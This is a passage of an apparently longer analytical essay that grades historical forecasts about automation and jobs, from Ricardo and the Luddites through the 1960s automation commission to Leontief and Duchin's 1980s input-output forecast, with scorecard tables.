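McCulloch's claim about total employment holds over every period. Mokyr and colleagues conclude that large-scale technological unemployment did not occur. The flat wages of 1800 to 1830 are consistent with this, because the workforce was growing quickly and wages would have fallen if demand for labour had not grown too. But those flat wages also show that a society can avoid mass unemployment for thirty years without most workers becoming better off.

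Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New technology raised the demand for factories, machines and cities, which raised profits. Capitalists saved part of those profits, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. When Allen removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because the economy no longer had to equip so many new workers. This is close to Ricardo's account of how savings would restore the demand for labour, though Ricardo expected it to happen "soon" and it took several decades.

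Some historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly. If so, workers would have gained the most from the Industrial Revolution, and the reassuring forecasts would have come true decades earlier. Allen objects that Clark's estimates of early property income rely on rents from new lettings, which rose before average rents did during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. He also finds a pause in wage growth in Clark's own series, though a milder one.

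Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but argues that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because wages kept pace with output per worker when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but not when measured against the prices of what they bought. If Crafts is right, workers did gain little, but Engels was wrong about who got the difference.

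I would still mark the claim of equal gains as wrong at ten years. Allen and Crafts agree that purchasing power lagged, and Mokyr and colleagues cite a review by Hans-Joachim Voth, who concluded that workers had achieved the period's modest gains by working longer and harder. The size of the lag is less certain than the percentages in the table suggest.

Engels's account of stagnating wages fits the sixty years before he wrote, at least on Allen's figures. Anyone who took it as a prediction that wages would keep stagnating would have been wrong within thirty years, since by 1875 real wages had risen by about 44% and output per worker by about 38%.

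### Weavers, spinners and machine-breakers

Average wages cover both workers who gained from machinery and workers whose trades it destroyed. According to Mokyr and colleagues, factories quickly wiped out the workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815. Factory wages rose while the real incomes of most home workers and independent craftsmen fell. The transition took about one generation. The weavers' children could work in cotton mills or become engineers and telegraph operators, and emigration to North America became more common after 1840. Average wages took 30 years to rise by a fifth after Ricardo's chapter appeared, which was much of a weaver's working life.

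Hand spinners, mostly women working at home, had lost much of their work to spinning machines even earlier. Their later earnings are too poorly recorded to judge how well they recovered.

In their petitions and protests, workers made demands more often than forecasts. Ricardo's summary of their opinion, that machinery is "frequently detrimental to their interests", comes closest to a claim that can be scored, and he thought they were right. The protesters' motives were mixed. In the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816, Nottingham workers cared more about low wages and working practices than about machines, and in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a wider dispute. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who finished cloth by hand, did set out to stop mechanization.

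Mokyr and colleagues conclude that the Luddites' fear of impoverishment did not come true. That is fair for British workers as a class over the century, but not for handloom weavers over any period that mattered to them. The farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 are harder to judge because they slowed mechanization, so their alarm may have partly prevented the harm they feared.

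### The American dispute of the 1920s and 1930s

By the end of the nineteenth century, most economists outside the Marxist tradition had stopped worrying about machinery. The worry returned in the United States after the First World War, when factories began to produce more with fewer people. Trade unions made the case for alarm in a statement in *Unemployment in the United States*, from around 1930. Factory employment had grown by about 40% in each of the two decades before 1919, but between 1919 and 1929 it fell by 585,000 workers while output rose by 42%. Over the same decade, population growth added more than five and a half million people who wanted wage work. The unions argued that garages, hotels, beauty parlors and other growing businesses could not employ nearly enough of these six million people.

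Harry Jerome wrote *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute. He reported estimates by the economist David Weintraub that higher output per worker had made 32 of every 100 factory workers of 1920 unnecessary by 1929, and that growth in production had created work for 27 of them. In factories, railroads and coal mines together, 3.3 million jobs had disappeared and 2.3 million new ones had appeared.

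Weintraub also estimated that factories took about a year and a half to absorb displaced workers when no recession interfered. This is a rare estimate of adjustment time from the period, but it counts jobs rather than people. If a factory dismissed 100 50-year-old men and later hired 100 20-year-old men, all the dismissed workers would count as absorbed.

Economists disagreed about whether the missing million jobs would appear elsewhere. Paul Douglas argued in 1930 that money saved on labour would be spent on other things and create equivalent work. Alvin Hansen replied, in effect, that wages were too rigid for this to happen smoothly, and that some workers might never find new jobs. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey, in *The Decline of American Capitalism*, dismissed the observation that more Americans had jobs in 1929 than in 1899, arguing that rising efficiency had raised the normal level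 of unemployment even during the boom.

Jerome found no convincing case for ever-growing permanent unemployment. One of his reasons, that the share of the population reporting an occupation had not fallen much, was weak because the census recorded occupations even for people without jobs. The April 1930 unemployment count is better evidence. With the Depression under way, 2.4 million people were out of a job and looking for one, and another 760,000 were on unpaid layoff. If six million people had needed new jobs since 1919, other employers must have supplied roughly half of those jobs or more, so the unions were right about factories but too pessimistic about the rest of the economy.

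The same census shows how hard it was to tell which job losses machines had caused. Only about 4% of the jobless gave a reason that fell under "industrial policy", which included the introduction of machinery. More than a third gave uninformative answers such as "no work", and many dismissed workers had no way of knowing why their employer needed fewer people.

As the Depression continued, alarming forecasts became more persuasive. Ewan Clague, who later headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote in 1935 that workers would be displaced faster than they were reabsorbed, which would keep technological unemployment high, but he gave no date. Unemployment did stay high for the next five years, then almost vanished during the Second World War, although employers kept their machines. This supports the view of Edna Lonigan, a Labor Department economist who insisted in 1939 that machines had little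 to do with the unemployment of the time.

### Lubin's survey of dismissed workers

None of these totals showed what happened to the people who lost their jobs. Isador Lubin (1929), in *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry*, tried to find out for the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. He studied 754 workers whom factories in three American cities had laid off. The union statement in *Unemployment in the United States* summarizes the results:

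- Of those who found work, only 11.5% did so within a month. More than 60% waited over three months, and 32% waited six months or more.
- Fewer than a tenth of the dismissed workers got their old jobs back.
- Among those who found work, 54% had to change occupation completely. Trained clothing cutters became gas station attendants and watchmen, and a machinist sold hosiery by mail order.
- Of the men who found work, 48% took lower pay.
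- Few men over 45 found work at all.

The unions had an interest in making the results look bad, but Jerome reports a similar figure for pay from the same survey, with 46% earning at least as much in the new job as in the old. The share was about 54% in a comparable study by Robert Myers, and it was lower than Lubin's in one by Clague and W. J. Couper, especially for women.

The waiting times describe only people who had already found work, so the full sample probably waited longer. The layoffs also took place in 1928, when the economy was booming. But Lubin had no comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs, and not everyone in the sample had lost a job to a machine. The survey is good evidence that dismissed factory workers struggled to find new work, but it can't show how much of that difficulty automation caused.

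Jerome cautiously concluded from these studies that new technology tended to leave the people it displaced unemployed for a substantial period and often forced them into lower-paid work. He expected adjustment to be hardest where the change was fast and the lost skill was valuable.

### Telephone operators and their successors

The switch to dial telephones provides the comparison group that Lubin lacked. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. Whether and when a place switched depended most on its size, so they compared places of similar size.

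To follow the serving operators, they matched each one with working women of similar age, race and family circumstances in the same neighborhood. They then checked whether operators fell further behind these neighbors in towns that switched than in towns that did not. Comparing towns matters because many young women then left work when they married, whether or not their jobs were automated.

Ten years later, operators in towns that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be telephone operators. Operators elsewhere were more likely than their neighbors to be doing this work, and the 8 points equal about a third of that gap. Very few moved to other jobs at the telephone company. Those still working were in occupations that paid roughly 5% less than those of former operators elsewhere, and the older ones were more likely to have left town.

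By contrast, the switch had almost no effect on employment among the young women who came after them. It removed operator jobs equal in number to 0.66% of all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that supplied most operators, but the share of this group with any job rose by 0.03 percentage points. Those over 20 often found secretarial jobs at similar pay, while younger women were more likely to end up in lower-paid restaurant work.

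That result has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8 points, so the employment figures alone cannot firmly rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs removed. The evidence on pay is even weaker and is compatible with a change of 10% up or down. The growth of other occupations makes recovery the most likely explanation, except in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

National totals for the occupation hid most of this. Jerome's figures show that the Bell system, AT&T's network of telephone companies, employed more operators in 1930 than in 1921 because the number of calls had grown so much. At the 1921 rate of calls per operator, it would have needed another 69,000. Census figures for the whole industry show that the number of operators fell from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940. The number of white, American-born operators aged 16 to 25 fell much further, from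 about 108,000 to 42,000, as companies stopped hiring beginners and older women kept many of the remaining jobs.

A forecaster in 1925 would have been right to say that girls leaving school in towns that switched to dial telephones would find work, but wrong to say that the operators themselves would soon be as well off as before. By the next census, the loss to the job market was too small to detect, but a gap in employment remained for operators over 25 even after ten years. Nobody measured how large that gap was at the start, so the operators' adjustment time is unknown, but it was clearly much longer than the market's. There had been the same difference between handloom weavers and their children a century earlier.

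### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery does not reduce the total demand for labour | McCulloch, 1830 | Total employment | Reassuring | No large-scale technological unemployment in Britain | Right at 10, 30 and 80 years |
| Workers gain equally from machinery | Ricardo, before 1821 | Distribution | Reassuring | Wages lagged behind output until mid-century, then caught up | Wrong at 10 years, partly right at 30, right at 80 |
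| Workers suffer if machinery reduces total output | Ricardo, 1821 | Total employment | Alarming | Output grew | Cannot be scored |
| All classes gain if total output does not fall | Ricardo, 1821 | Distribution | Reassuring | Real wages up 1% after 10 years, 20% after 30 | Wrong at 10 years, right at 30 and 80 |
| Machinery often harms workers | British workers, as reported in 1821 | Distribution | Alarming | Handloom weavers' incomes fell; average wages eventually rose | Right for hand trades, wrong for workers as a whole at 80 years |
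| Wages stagnate while output grows | Engels, 1845 | Distribution | Alarming | Wages up 44% by 1875, output per worker up 38% | Wrong at 30 years, if a forecast |
| Growing industries cannot employ those whom factories no longer need | US trade unions, about 1930 | Total employment | Alarming | Factory jobs fell, but other industries supplied roughly half the jobs needed or more | Partly right |
| Savings on labour create equivalent jobs elsewhere | Douglas, 1930 | Total employment | Reassuring | The Depression hides the effect | Cannot be scored |
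| Displaced workers often face long unemployment and lower pay | Jerome, 1934 | Speed and distribution | Alarming | Telephone operators still worse off after ten years | Right |
| Displacement will outpace reabsorption | Clague, 1935 | Speed | Alarming | High unemployment until about 1940, very low in wartime | Right at 5 years, wrong at 10 |

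## Scoring the automation debate of 1949 to 1966

After the Second World War, Americans began to argue about computers as well as factory machines. Between 1949 and 1966 a mathematician, a management theorist, an expert panel, a group of activists and a national commission all forecast what automation would do to jobs. These forecasts are harder to score than earlier ones because the federal tax cut of 1964 and the large military build-up for the Vietnam War, which began in 1965, both raised employment before the forecast periods ended.

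### Wiener's depression and Simon's machines

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician known for his work on automatic control, wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union. The letter is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). Portside quotes Wiener's guess that a critical situation was bound to arise "under any condition in some ten to twenty years". He thought large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years if a war forced employers to replace workers called up for service. Bailey's *Were the Luddites right?* quotes another line, in which Wiener expected computers to lead to "the factory without employees".

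Wiener went further in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labor, and that anyone who competes with slave labor must accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment so bad that "even the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke." His argument is strongest where a machine can do a worker's whole job, because a worker whose job is only half automated may become more valuable in the other half.

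The book predicts a slump worse than the 1930s but gives no date. Combined with the letter, which gives a date but no size, it amounts to a forecast of such a slump at some point between 1959 and 1969. The highest annual unemployment rate in those years was 6.7%, in 1961, compared with more than 20% at the worst of the Depression. A naive forecast that unemployment would stay at its 1949 rate of 5.9% would have missed the average for 1959 to 1969 by about one point. Wiener's forecast missed it by at least 15 points, which gives him a skill score of about −13 or lower.

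The score for Wiener's war forecast depends on which war he meant. If he meant the Korean War, which began in 1950, the 3.0% unemployment rate in 1952 counts against the forecast. But according to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he was thinking of a third world war, after which machines would keep doing the jobs that soldiers had left. That war never came, so on this reading nobody can score the forecast.

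The online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* calls Wiener's predictions naive in hindsight. Some readers replied in the comments that he was describing a world in which machines could do an average person's thinking, which had not yet arrived. The book supports that reading, but in the letter Wiener expected trouble "under any condition".

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made much bolder predictions about the technology but was much less worried about jobs. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Secondary accounts date the sentence anywhere from 1956 to 1965, and usually cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The prediction was wrong whichever date is correct, because machines couldn't do every job by 1985 and still can't.

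Simon nevertheless expected people to stay employed. He reasoned that even if machines could do everything, employers would still use people where people's relative advantage was greatest, such as in face-to-face services. About 60% of American adults had jobs in 1985, up from 56% in 1965, so his employment forecast was right. But his reasoning remains untested because the machines he had in mind never appeared.

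### The RAND panel of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964) made the most systematic forecast of the period in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They polled experts for RAND using the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. This was meant to stop eloquent or eminent people from swaying the group. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 replied at least once, and just over half of those were RAND staff or consultants. Automation was one of six subjects, each with its own panel. On average a panel returned 14 or 15 questionnaires in each of four rounds.

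In the first round, the experts listed developments they expected. In the second, they divided 100 percentage points among future periods for each development, according to when they thought it would happen. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the development a 50% chance of happening, and took the median of those years as the panel's date. The science panel's median for reliable weather forecasts, for example, was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

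In the third round, the experts learned where a consensus had formed, and those who disagreed could explain why. For disputed items, they gave the years by which they were 50% and 90% confident that the event would have happened. In the fourth round, they saw the minority's reasons and were asked again. Answers usually moved closer together, but this may be partly because the questions became clearer. For example, the automation panel was first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer later asked instead when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150.

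The panel's median date for office automation "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force" was 1975, but the answers probably varied widely. Across the panels, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as separated the median date from 1964. For a median of 1975, that implies a span of about 11 years, from roughly 1971 to 1982. The date given with 90% confidence was typically 1.8 times as far from 1964 as the date given with 50% confidence, which suggests about 1984 for this forecast.

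The forecast is also ambiguous, because the panel may have meant a quarter of all workers or a quarter of office and service workers. About 70.4 million Americans had jobs in 1964, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of a national commission that Congress had set up to study automation. A quarter of all workers would be 17.6 million people, so automation would have had to displace nearly nine in ten of the country's 10.7 million clerical workers and 9.3 million service workers. A quarter of office and service workers would be five million people.

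On either reading, the forecast was wrong if displacement means a net loss of jobs. By 1975 the United States had about 15 million clerical workers and nearly 12 million service workers. Computers may have taken over many tasks while growing firms hired more clerks for other work, but nobody counted those tasks. The panel's 50% confidence in displacement by 1975 gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. If the panel was 90% confident in displacement by 1984, that forecast gets 0.81, which is much worse, because the displacement hadn't happened by then either.

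The panel also gave even odds that by 2024 international agreements would use the gains from automation to guarantee everyone in the world a minimum standard of living, but no such agreement exists.

### Upheaval and countermeasures

Almost all members of the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, but most thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The panel rated ten countermeasures that its members had proposed.

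| Countermeasure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types of employment | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Retraining people displaced by automation | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| All-out vocational training | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Education for leisure | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
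| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, including US ones | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Two compulsory years of education after high school | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| A law shortening the work week by 20% | Minor to moderate | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Massive public works, as in the 1930s | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| A law lowering the retirement age by five years | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
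| A law protecting household and service jobs from automation | None to minor | Negative | Minor |

The majority's confidence is surprising given these ratings. Only new types of employment scored above "moderate" for effectiveness, and that is more a hoped-for result than a policy. Tax cuts, which Congress had passed a few months before Gordon and Helmer published, aren't on the list.

The probability ratings have no dates, so they can be checked only roughly. The panel correctly rated retraining as likely, leaving aside whether it worked, and laws protecting service jobs as unlikely. It was wrong about the shorter work week, since the American legal standard is still 40 hours. Congress never made two years of education after high school compulsory, and it later raised the age for a full public pension instead of lowering it.

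Neither side of the argument about upheaval can be scored. Riots broke out in Los Angeles in 1965 and Detroit in 1967, but unemployment was low or falling at the time, and segregation and police violence are at least as plausible causes as automation. The majority gave no date and didn't say which countermeasures would be enough.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum. The committee argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor. It also argued that most people could buy goods only if they had a job, so every lost job reduced demand and put other people out of work. The committee proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right.

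As evidence, the committee cited a rise in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that eight million people wanted work, twice the official number. It said that private industry had created, "through its own efforts", only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. It concluded that if automation proved as effective in services as many authorities expected, private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

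Private employment outside farming rose from about 49 million in 1964 to 62 million in 1975, even though 1975 was a recession year. The committee's forecast was conditional, which could excuse the error, but the committee had also chosen an unrepresentative period that began in a boom and ended in a weak recovery. It also expected productivity growth to speed up, but growth slowed sharply after 1973.

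The committee wrote that the unemployment rate of Black workers could not be expected to "drop substantially". This forecast is harder to judge because it was wrong after five years but right after eleven. The rate for nonwhite workers, most of whom were Black, fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, then rose to about 14% in 1975.

### Weak demand or the wrong skills?

Unemployment was only 2.9% in 1953, but it was higher at the peak of each later boom than at the peak before. Economists disagreed about the reason. Structuralists blamed automation, which they thought was destroying jobs for less-educated workers and creating jobs that those workers couldn't do. The president's Council of Economic Advisers blamed weak demand and considered 4% unemployment normal and achievable.

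Charles Killingsworth, a leading structuralist at Michigan State University, told a Senate committee in 1963 that if the government stimulated spending, employers would run short of educated workers long before unemployment fell to 4%. The Council, by contrast, expected the extra spending to create jobs for workers at every level of education.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow and Walter Reuther, largely agreed with the Council. It explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. If $p$ is the growth of output per hour, $n$ the growth of the labor force, $h$ the yearly fall in working hours and $g$ the growth of total output, all in percent, the unemployment rate changes by roughly

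$$\Delta u \approx p + n - h - g$$

percentage points a year. For the late 1960s the Commission expected $p$ to be about 2.8 and $n$ about 1.9, and $h$ had been running at 0.3 to 0.4. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4%. The Commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment. Over seven years that adds up to 2.8 points, about the same as the actual rise from 2.9% to 5.6%.

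This arithmetic can't show which side was right, because unemployment rises both when productivity grows quickly and when output grows slowly. A structuralist could accept every number and still blame automation. The experience of 1965, after the tax cut, is better evidence. Unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If the least-educated workers had been unable to do the available jobs, their unemployment would not have fallen the most.

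The Commission compared the labor market to a line in which employers hire from the front. People's places in line depend on their education, race and age, and total demand determines how far down the line employers hire. On this view, automation can affect who is unemployed without changing the number of unemployed people.

### How far 3.8% unemployment settles the dispute

Unemployment was 4.0% when the Commission finished its report and 3.8% in February 1966, the month on the report's cover. Killingsworth's forecast had therefore failed within three years. The tax cut does not excuse his error, because he had predicted what would happen if the government stimulated demand. It does not excuse the Ad Hoc Committee either, because Congress had already passed the tax cut when the committee wrote that raising demand would become harder every year.

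The Vietnam War is a more serious complication, but it can't explain most of the fall. Unemployment had already dropped by 1.0 of the 1.6 points, from 5.4% in early 1964 to 4.4% in July 1965, when Johnson announced the large build-up. Between mid-1965 and mid-1966 the armed forces grew by about 440,000, or 0.6% of the labor force. Even if all those recruits would otherwise have been unemployed, the rate in mid-1966 would have been about 4.4%.

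This estimate leaves out jobs in factories that supplied the military. But military orders are also a form of demand, and they could not have led factories to hire people who lacked the skills for the jobs. The war makes it harder to say how much of the fall was due to the tax cut, but it gives little support to the structuralists' argument.

It does make the result less useful as a guide to later years. Consumer prices rose by 1.6% in 1965 and 5.5% in 1969, so the economy may not have been able to sustain such low unemployment. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5%. The Commission had written that if unemployment crept up again it would be "the fault of public policy, not the fault of technological change." This claim can't be scored, because some government policy can be blamed for almost any rise.

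In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised a deeper objection: stimulating demand helps workers only while there is work they can do more cheaply than machines. The United States, for example, had about 20 million working horses in 1910, and a commission on horse employment in 1907 would have seen only steady growth. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of extra spending could have saved their jobs. The hiring of 1965 shows that there was still plenty of work for people, even those who had left school after eighth grade, but not how long that would last. The reviewer also complained that the Commission had ignored how automation might divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

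The Commission's forecast of total employment was very accurate. It published a government projection of 75.9 million wage and salary jobs outside farming in 1975, and the actual number was about 77 million. Extending the growth rate of 1947 to 1964 would have given about 70 million, so the projection's skill score against that baseline is above 0.8. The projection was conditional on 3% unemployment, and the actual rate was nearly three times that. Higher unemployment should have meant fewer jobs than projected, but there were more. Unemployment was high because the labor force had grown even faster than the number of jobs, so an accurate jobs forecast alone would not have predicted it.

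### The people at the back of the line

The Commission was less accurate about low-skilled work. It expected that demand for less-skilled workers would not fall, and that the number of operatives, such as machine operators and drivers, would rise from 12.9 million in 1964 to 14.8 million in 1975. The actual number of operatives in 1975 was again about 12.9 million. The number of laborers outside farming rose by about half a million, more than projected. Less-skilled work as a whole didn't shrink, but its share of all jobs fell faster than the Commission had expected, partly because of the recession.

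In the longer run, less-educated men did much worse. The readers who defended Wiener pointed out that the share of American men working or looking for work fell from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70% some sixty years later. Part of that fall came from growing numbers of students and pensioners, so figures for men aged 25 to 54 are a better test. The Council of Economic Advisers itself published these in 2016. In 1964, 97% of men in this age group with no more than a high school education were working or looking for work, compared with 98% of college graduates. By 2015 the figures were 83% and 94%.

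Weak demand alone can't explain a gap that grows over fifty years of booms and recessions, though automation is only one possible cause. The structuralists were wrong about why unemployment was high in 1963, but their description of who would lose out fits the following decades better than the Commission's projections do.

The Commission's chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that farm machinery had driven many Black workers to the cities just as technology was removing the factory jobs for which they could qualify. The Commission warned that even if nonwhite workers kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be about two and a half times the overall rate. The actual ratio was about 1.6. But the Commission had assumed 3% unemployment overall, which would have meant about 7.5% for nonwhite workers, and their actual rate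 was nearly twice that.

Bowen's concern about factory jobs proved justified. The economist Eric Gould later compared American cities between 1960 and 2010 and found that the decline of manufacturing reduced employment and wages among Black Americans. White Americans suffered similar but smaller losses, so the racial wage gap widened. Gould's results cover factory closures and foreign competition as well as automation, but they show that cities that lost factories didn't provide equally good work for the people who had depended on those factories.

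The Commission had never promised that strong demand alone would protect these workers, and it also recommended public jobs for people whom employers passed over and a minimum income for those who couldn't work. Congress paid for some public jobs in the 1970s but never guaranteed a job or an income, so the Commission's plan as a whole can't be scored. Reuther and four other members had complained in the report that it lacked urgency, and they saw the main obstacles as political.

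### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment worse than in the 1930s, with a crisis in 10 to 20 years | Wiener, 1949 and 1950 | Total employment | Alarming | Highest annual rate 6.7% between 1959 and 1969 | Wrong |
| Large-scale unemployment within two years if war comes | Wiener, 1949 | Total employment | Alarming | 3.0% in 1952; no world war | Wrong if Korea counts, otherwise cannot be scored |
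| Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Simon, by 1965 | Technology | Alarming | Not by 1985, nor since | Wrong |
| People will stay employed | Simon, by 1965 | Total employment | Reassuring | Share of adults with jobs up from 56% to 60% by 1985 | Right |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce by 1975 | RAND panel, 1964 | Total employment | Alarming | Clerical and service jobs grew | Wrong |
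| Global guarantee of a minimum living standard by 2024 | RAND panel, 1964 | Remedy | Reassuring | No such agreement | Wrong |
| Automation will bring social upheaval | A third of the RAND panel, 1964 | Distribution | Alarming | Riots, but with other likely causes | Cannot be scored |
| Countermeasures will prevent severe disruption | Majority of the RAND panel, 1964 | Remedy | Reassuring | No date or required measures given | Cannot be scored |
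| No significant private job creation | Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Total employment | Alarming | About 13 million more private jobs by 1975 | Wrong, unless its condition excuses it |
| Black unemployment will not drop substantially | Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Distribution | Alarming | Nonwhite rate 9.8% in 1964, 6.4% in 1969, about 14% in 1975 | Wrong at 5 years, right at 11 |
| Skill shortages will keep unemployment above 4% | Killingsworth, 1963 | Total employment | Alarming | 3.8% in February 1966 | Wrong |
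| Higher demand can bring unemployment down to 4% | Council of Economic Advisers, early 1960s | Total employment | Reassuring | 3.8% in February 1966, with some help from the war | Right |
| 75.9 million nonfarm wage and salary jobs in 1975 | National Commission, 1966 | Total employment | Reassuring | About 77 million | Right, though its unemployment assumption failed |
| Demand for less-skilled workers will not fall by 1975 | National Commission, 1966 | Distribution | Reassuring | Slight growth, well below the projection | Partly right |

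## Scoring the forecasts about microchips and office computers, 1978 to 2000

Worry about automation faded in the 1970s and returned around 1980, when the microprocessor, a computer's processing unit on a single silicon chip, made computing practical for small factories and ordinary offices. The most eminent pessimist was Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) noted that a million long-distance calls took several thousand telephone operators to handle in the late 1940s but only several hundred by the late 1950s. In a 1982 article, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he saw a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. He was wrong about the trend, as the US unemployment rate fell from above 10% that autumn to 4.0% in 2000.

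Leontief also made a more careful forecast with Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University. In their 1986 book, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy could adjust to it. They published their assumptions, so a grader can check which assumptions failed.

### How Leontief and Duchin made their forecast

Leontief had won his Nobel prize for the input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry to make its own products. If $f$ is what final customers want from each industry, $A$ the table of purchases and $x$ the total output of each industry, then

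$$x = Ax + f, \qquad L = \sum_i l_i x_i$$

where $l_i$ is the labor that industry $i$ needs per unit of output and $L$ is total employment. Automation lowers $l_i$ in the industries that adopt it, but it also changes $A$, because those industries buy more machines and somebody has to make them.

Suppose customers buy $100 million of banking services. Banks employ 10 people per $1 million of output and buy $10 million of machines, whose makers employ 8 people per $1 million. Total employment is 1,080. The banks then automate, which cuts their staff to 7 per $1 million of output and doubles their machine purchases to $20 million. Banks now employ 700 people and machine makers 160, a total of 860. Banking loses 30% of its jobs, while total employment falls by about 20%, because machine makers hire 80 more people.

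Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, describe how Leontief and Duchin applied the method. Leontief and Duchin took the government's forecast of final demand and estimated, mostly from case studies and their own judgment, how fast each industry would adopt computers, robots and electronic office equipment and how much labor each technology would save. They ran four scenarios. The baseline had no technical change after 1980, and two others added computers at a slower and a faster pace. All three required more workers than the country was likely to have, so in the fourth scenario they reduced demand until the jobs matched the available workers. Because that scenario assumes full employment, it can predict the kinds of jobs people will have but not unemployment.

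According to the National Academies' expert panel report *Technology and Employment* (1987), the main result was that computers would reduce the labor needed in 2000 by about 8% to 12%. No statistic isolates the labor that computers saved, so this figure can't be scored. The saving from all causes was much larger. Between 1980 and 2000, American output rose by about 94% and employment by about 37%, so each unit of output took roughly 30% less labor. The country still gained some 37 million jobs because output grew faster than labor per unit fell.

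The forecast for clerical workers is easier to check. In the full-employment scenario, their number fell from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995, while total employment grew by a third. Their share of all jobs fell from 16.8% to 12.4%. At that pace, the share would have reached about 11% in 2000.

### Was the error in the adoption rate or in the model?

Leontief and Duchin's assumptions about typing show how the forecast could go wrong. They assumed that 70% of typists would have word processors by 1990 and that each machine would save 80% of typing time. The labor needed for a given amount of typing would then fall by 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. They also assumed 24% of secretaries typed full-time and the rest typed for a fifth of their day. Typing therefore took up 39% of all secretaries' time, and word processors would save 22% of their total time.

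| Assumption | Fewer typists needed | Fewer secretaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% adoption, 80% time saved (Leontief and Duchin) | 56% | 22% |
| Half the adoption, same time saved | 28% | 11% |
| Same adoption, 20% time saved | 14% | 5% |

The Hunts, two economists at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, objected most strongly to the 80% figure for time saved, which came from a short, unsigned article in a trade magazine. Other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited found savings of up to 50%, and one research organization had saved only 20%.

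All of these percentages are for a fixed amount of typing. Leontief and Duchin assumed that good management could prevent word processors from creating extra work, but the Hunts expected people to ask for more drafts and more form letters. If the amount of typing doubled, even the 56% saving would reduce the number of typists by only 12%.

The model had the same gap for whole industries, because it did not account for customers buying more when products became cheaper. In the banking example, a 25% rise in demand would bring employment back to 1,075, almost where it started. Autor and Salomons, in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, list four ways automation can create jobs that offset its losses: growth in the automating industry, effects on its suppliers and customers, shifts between industries, and higher final demand. Leontief and Duchin's model included the links between suppliers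 and customers but largely missed the jobs that come from lower prices and higher incomes.

Forecasts about offices probably erred more on other points than on the rate of adoption. A Xerox vice president guessed that automation would affect 20 to 30 million office jobs by 1990. In 1989 about 37% of American workers, or some 43 million people, used a computer at work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for Congress, correctly predicted unusually fast and wide adoption, because an office could buy its equipment a little at a time.

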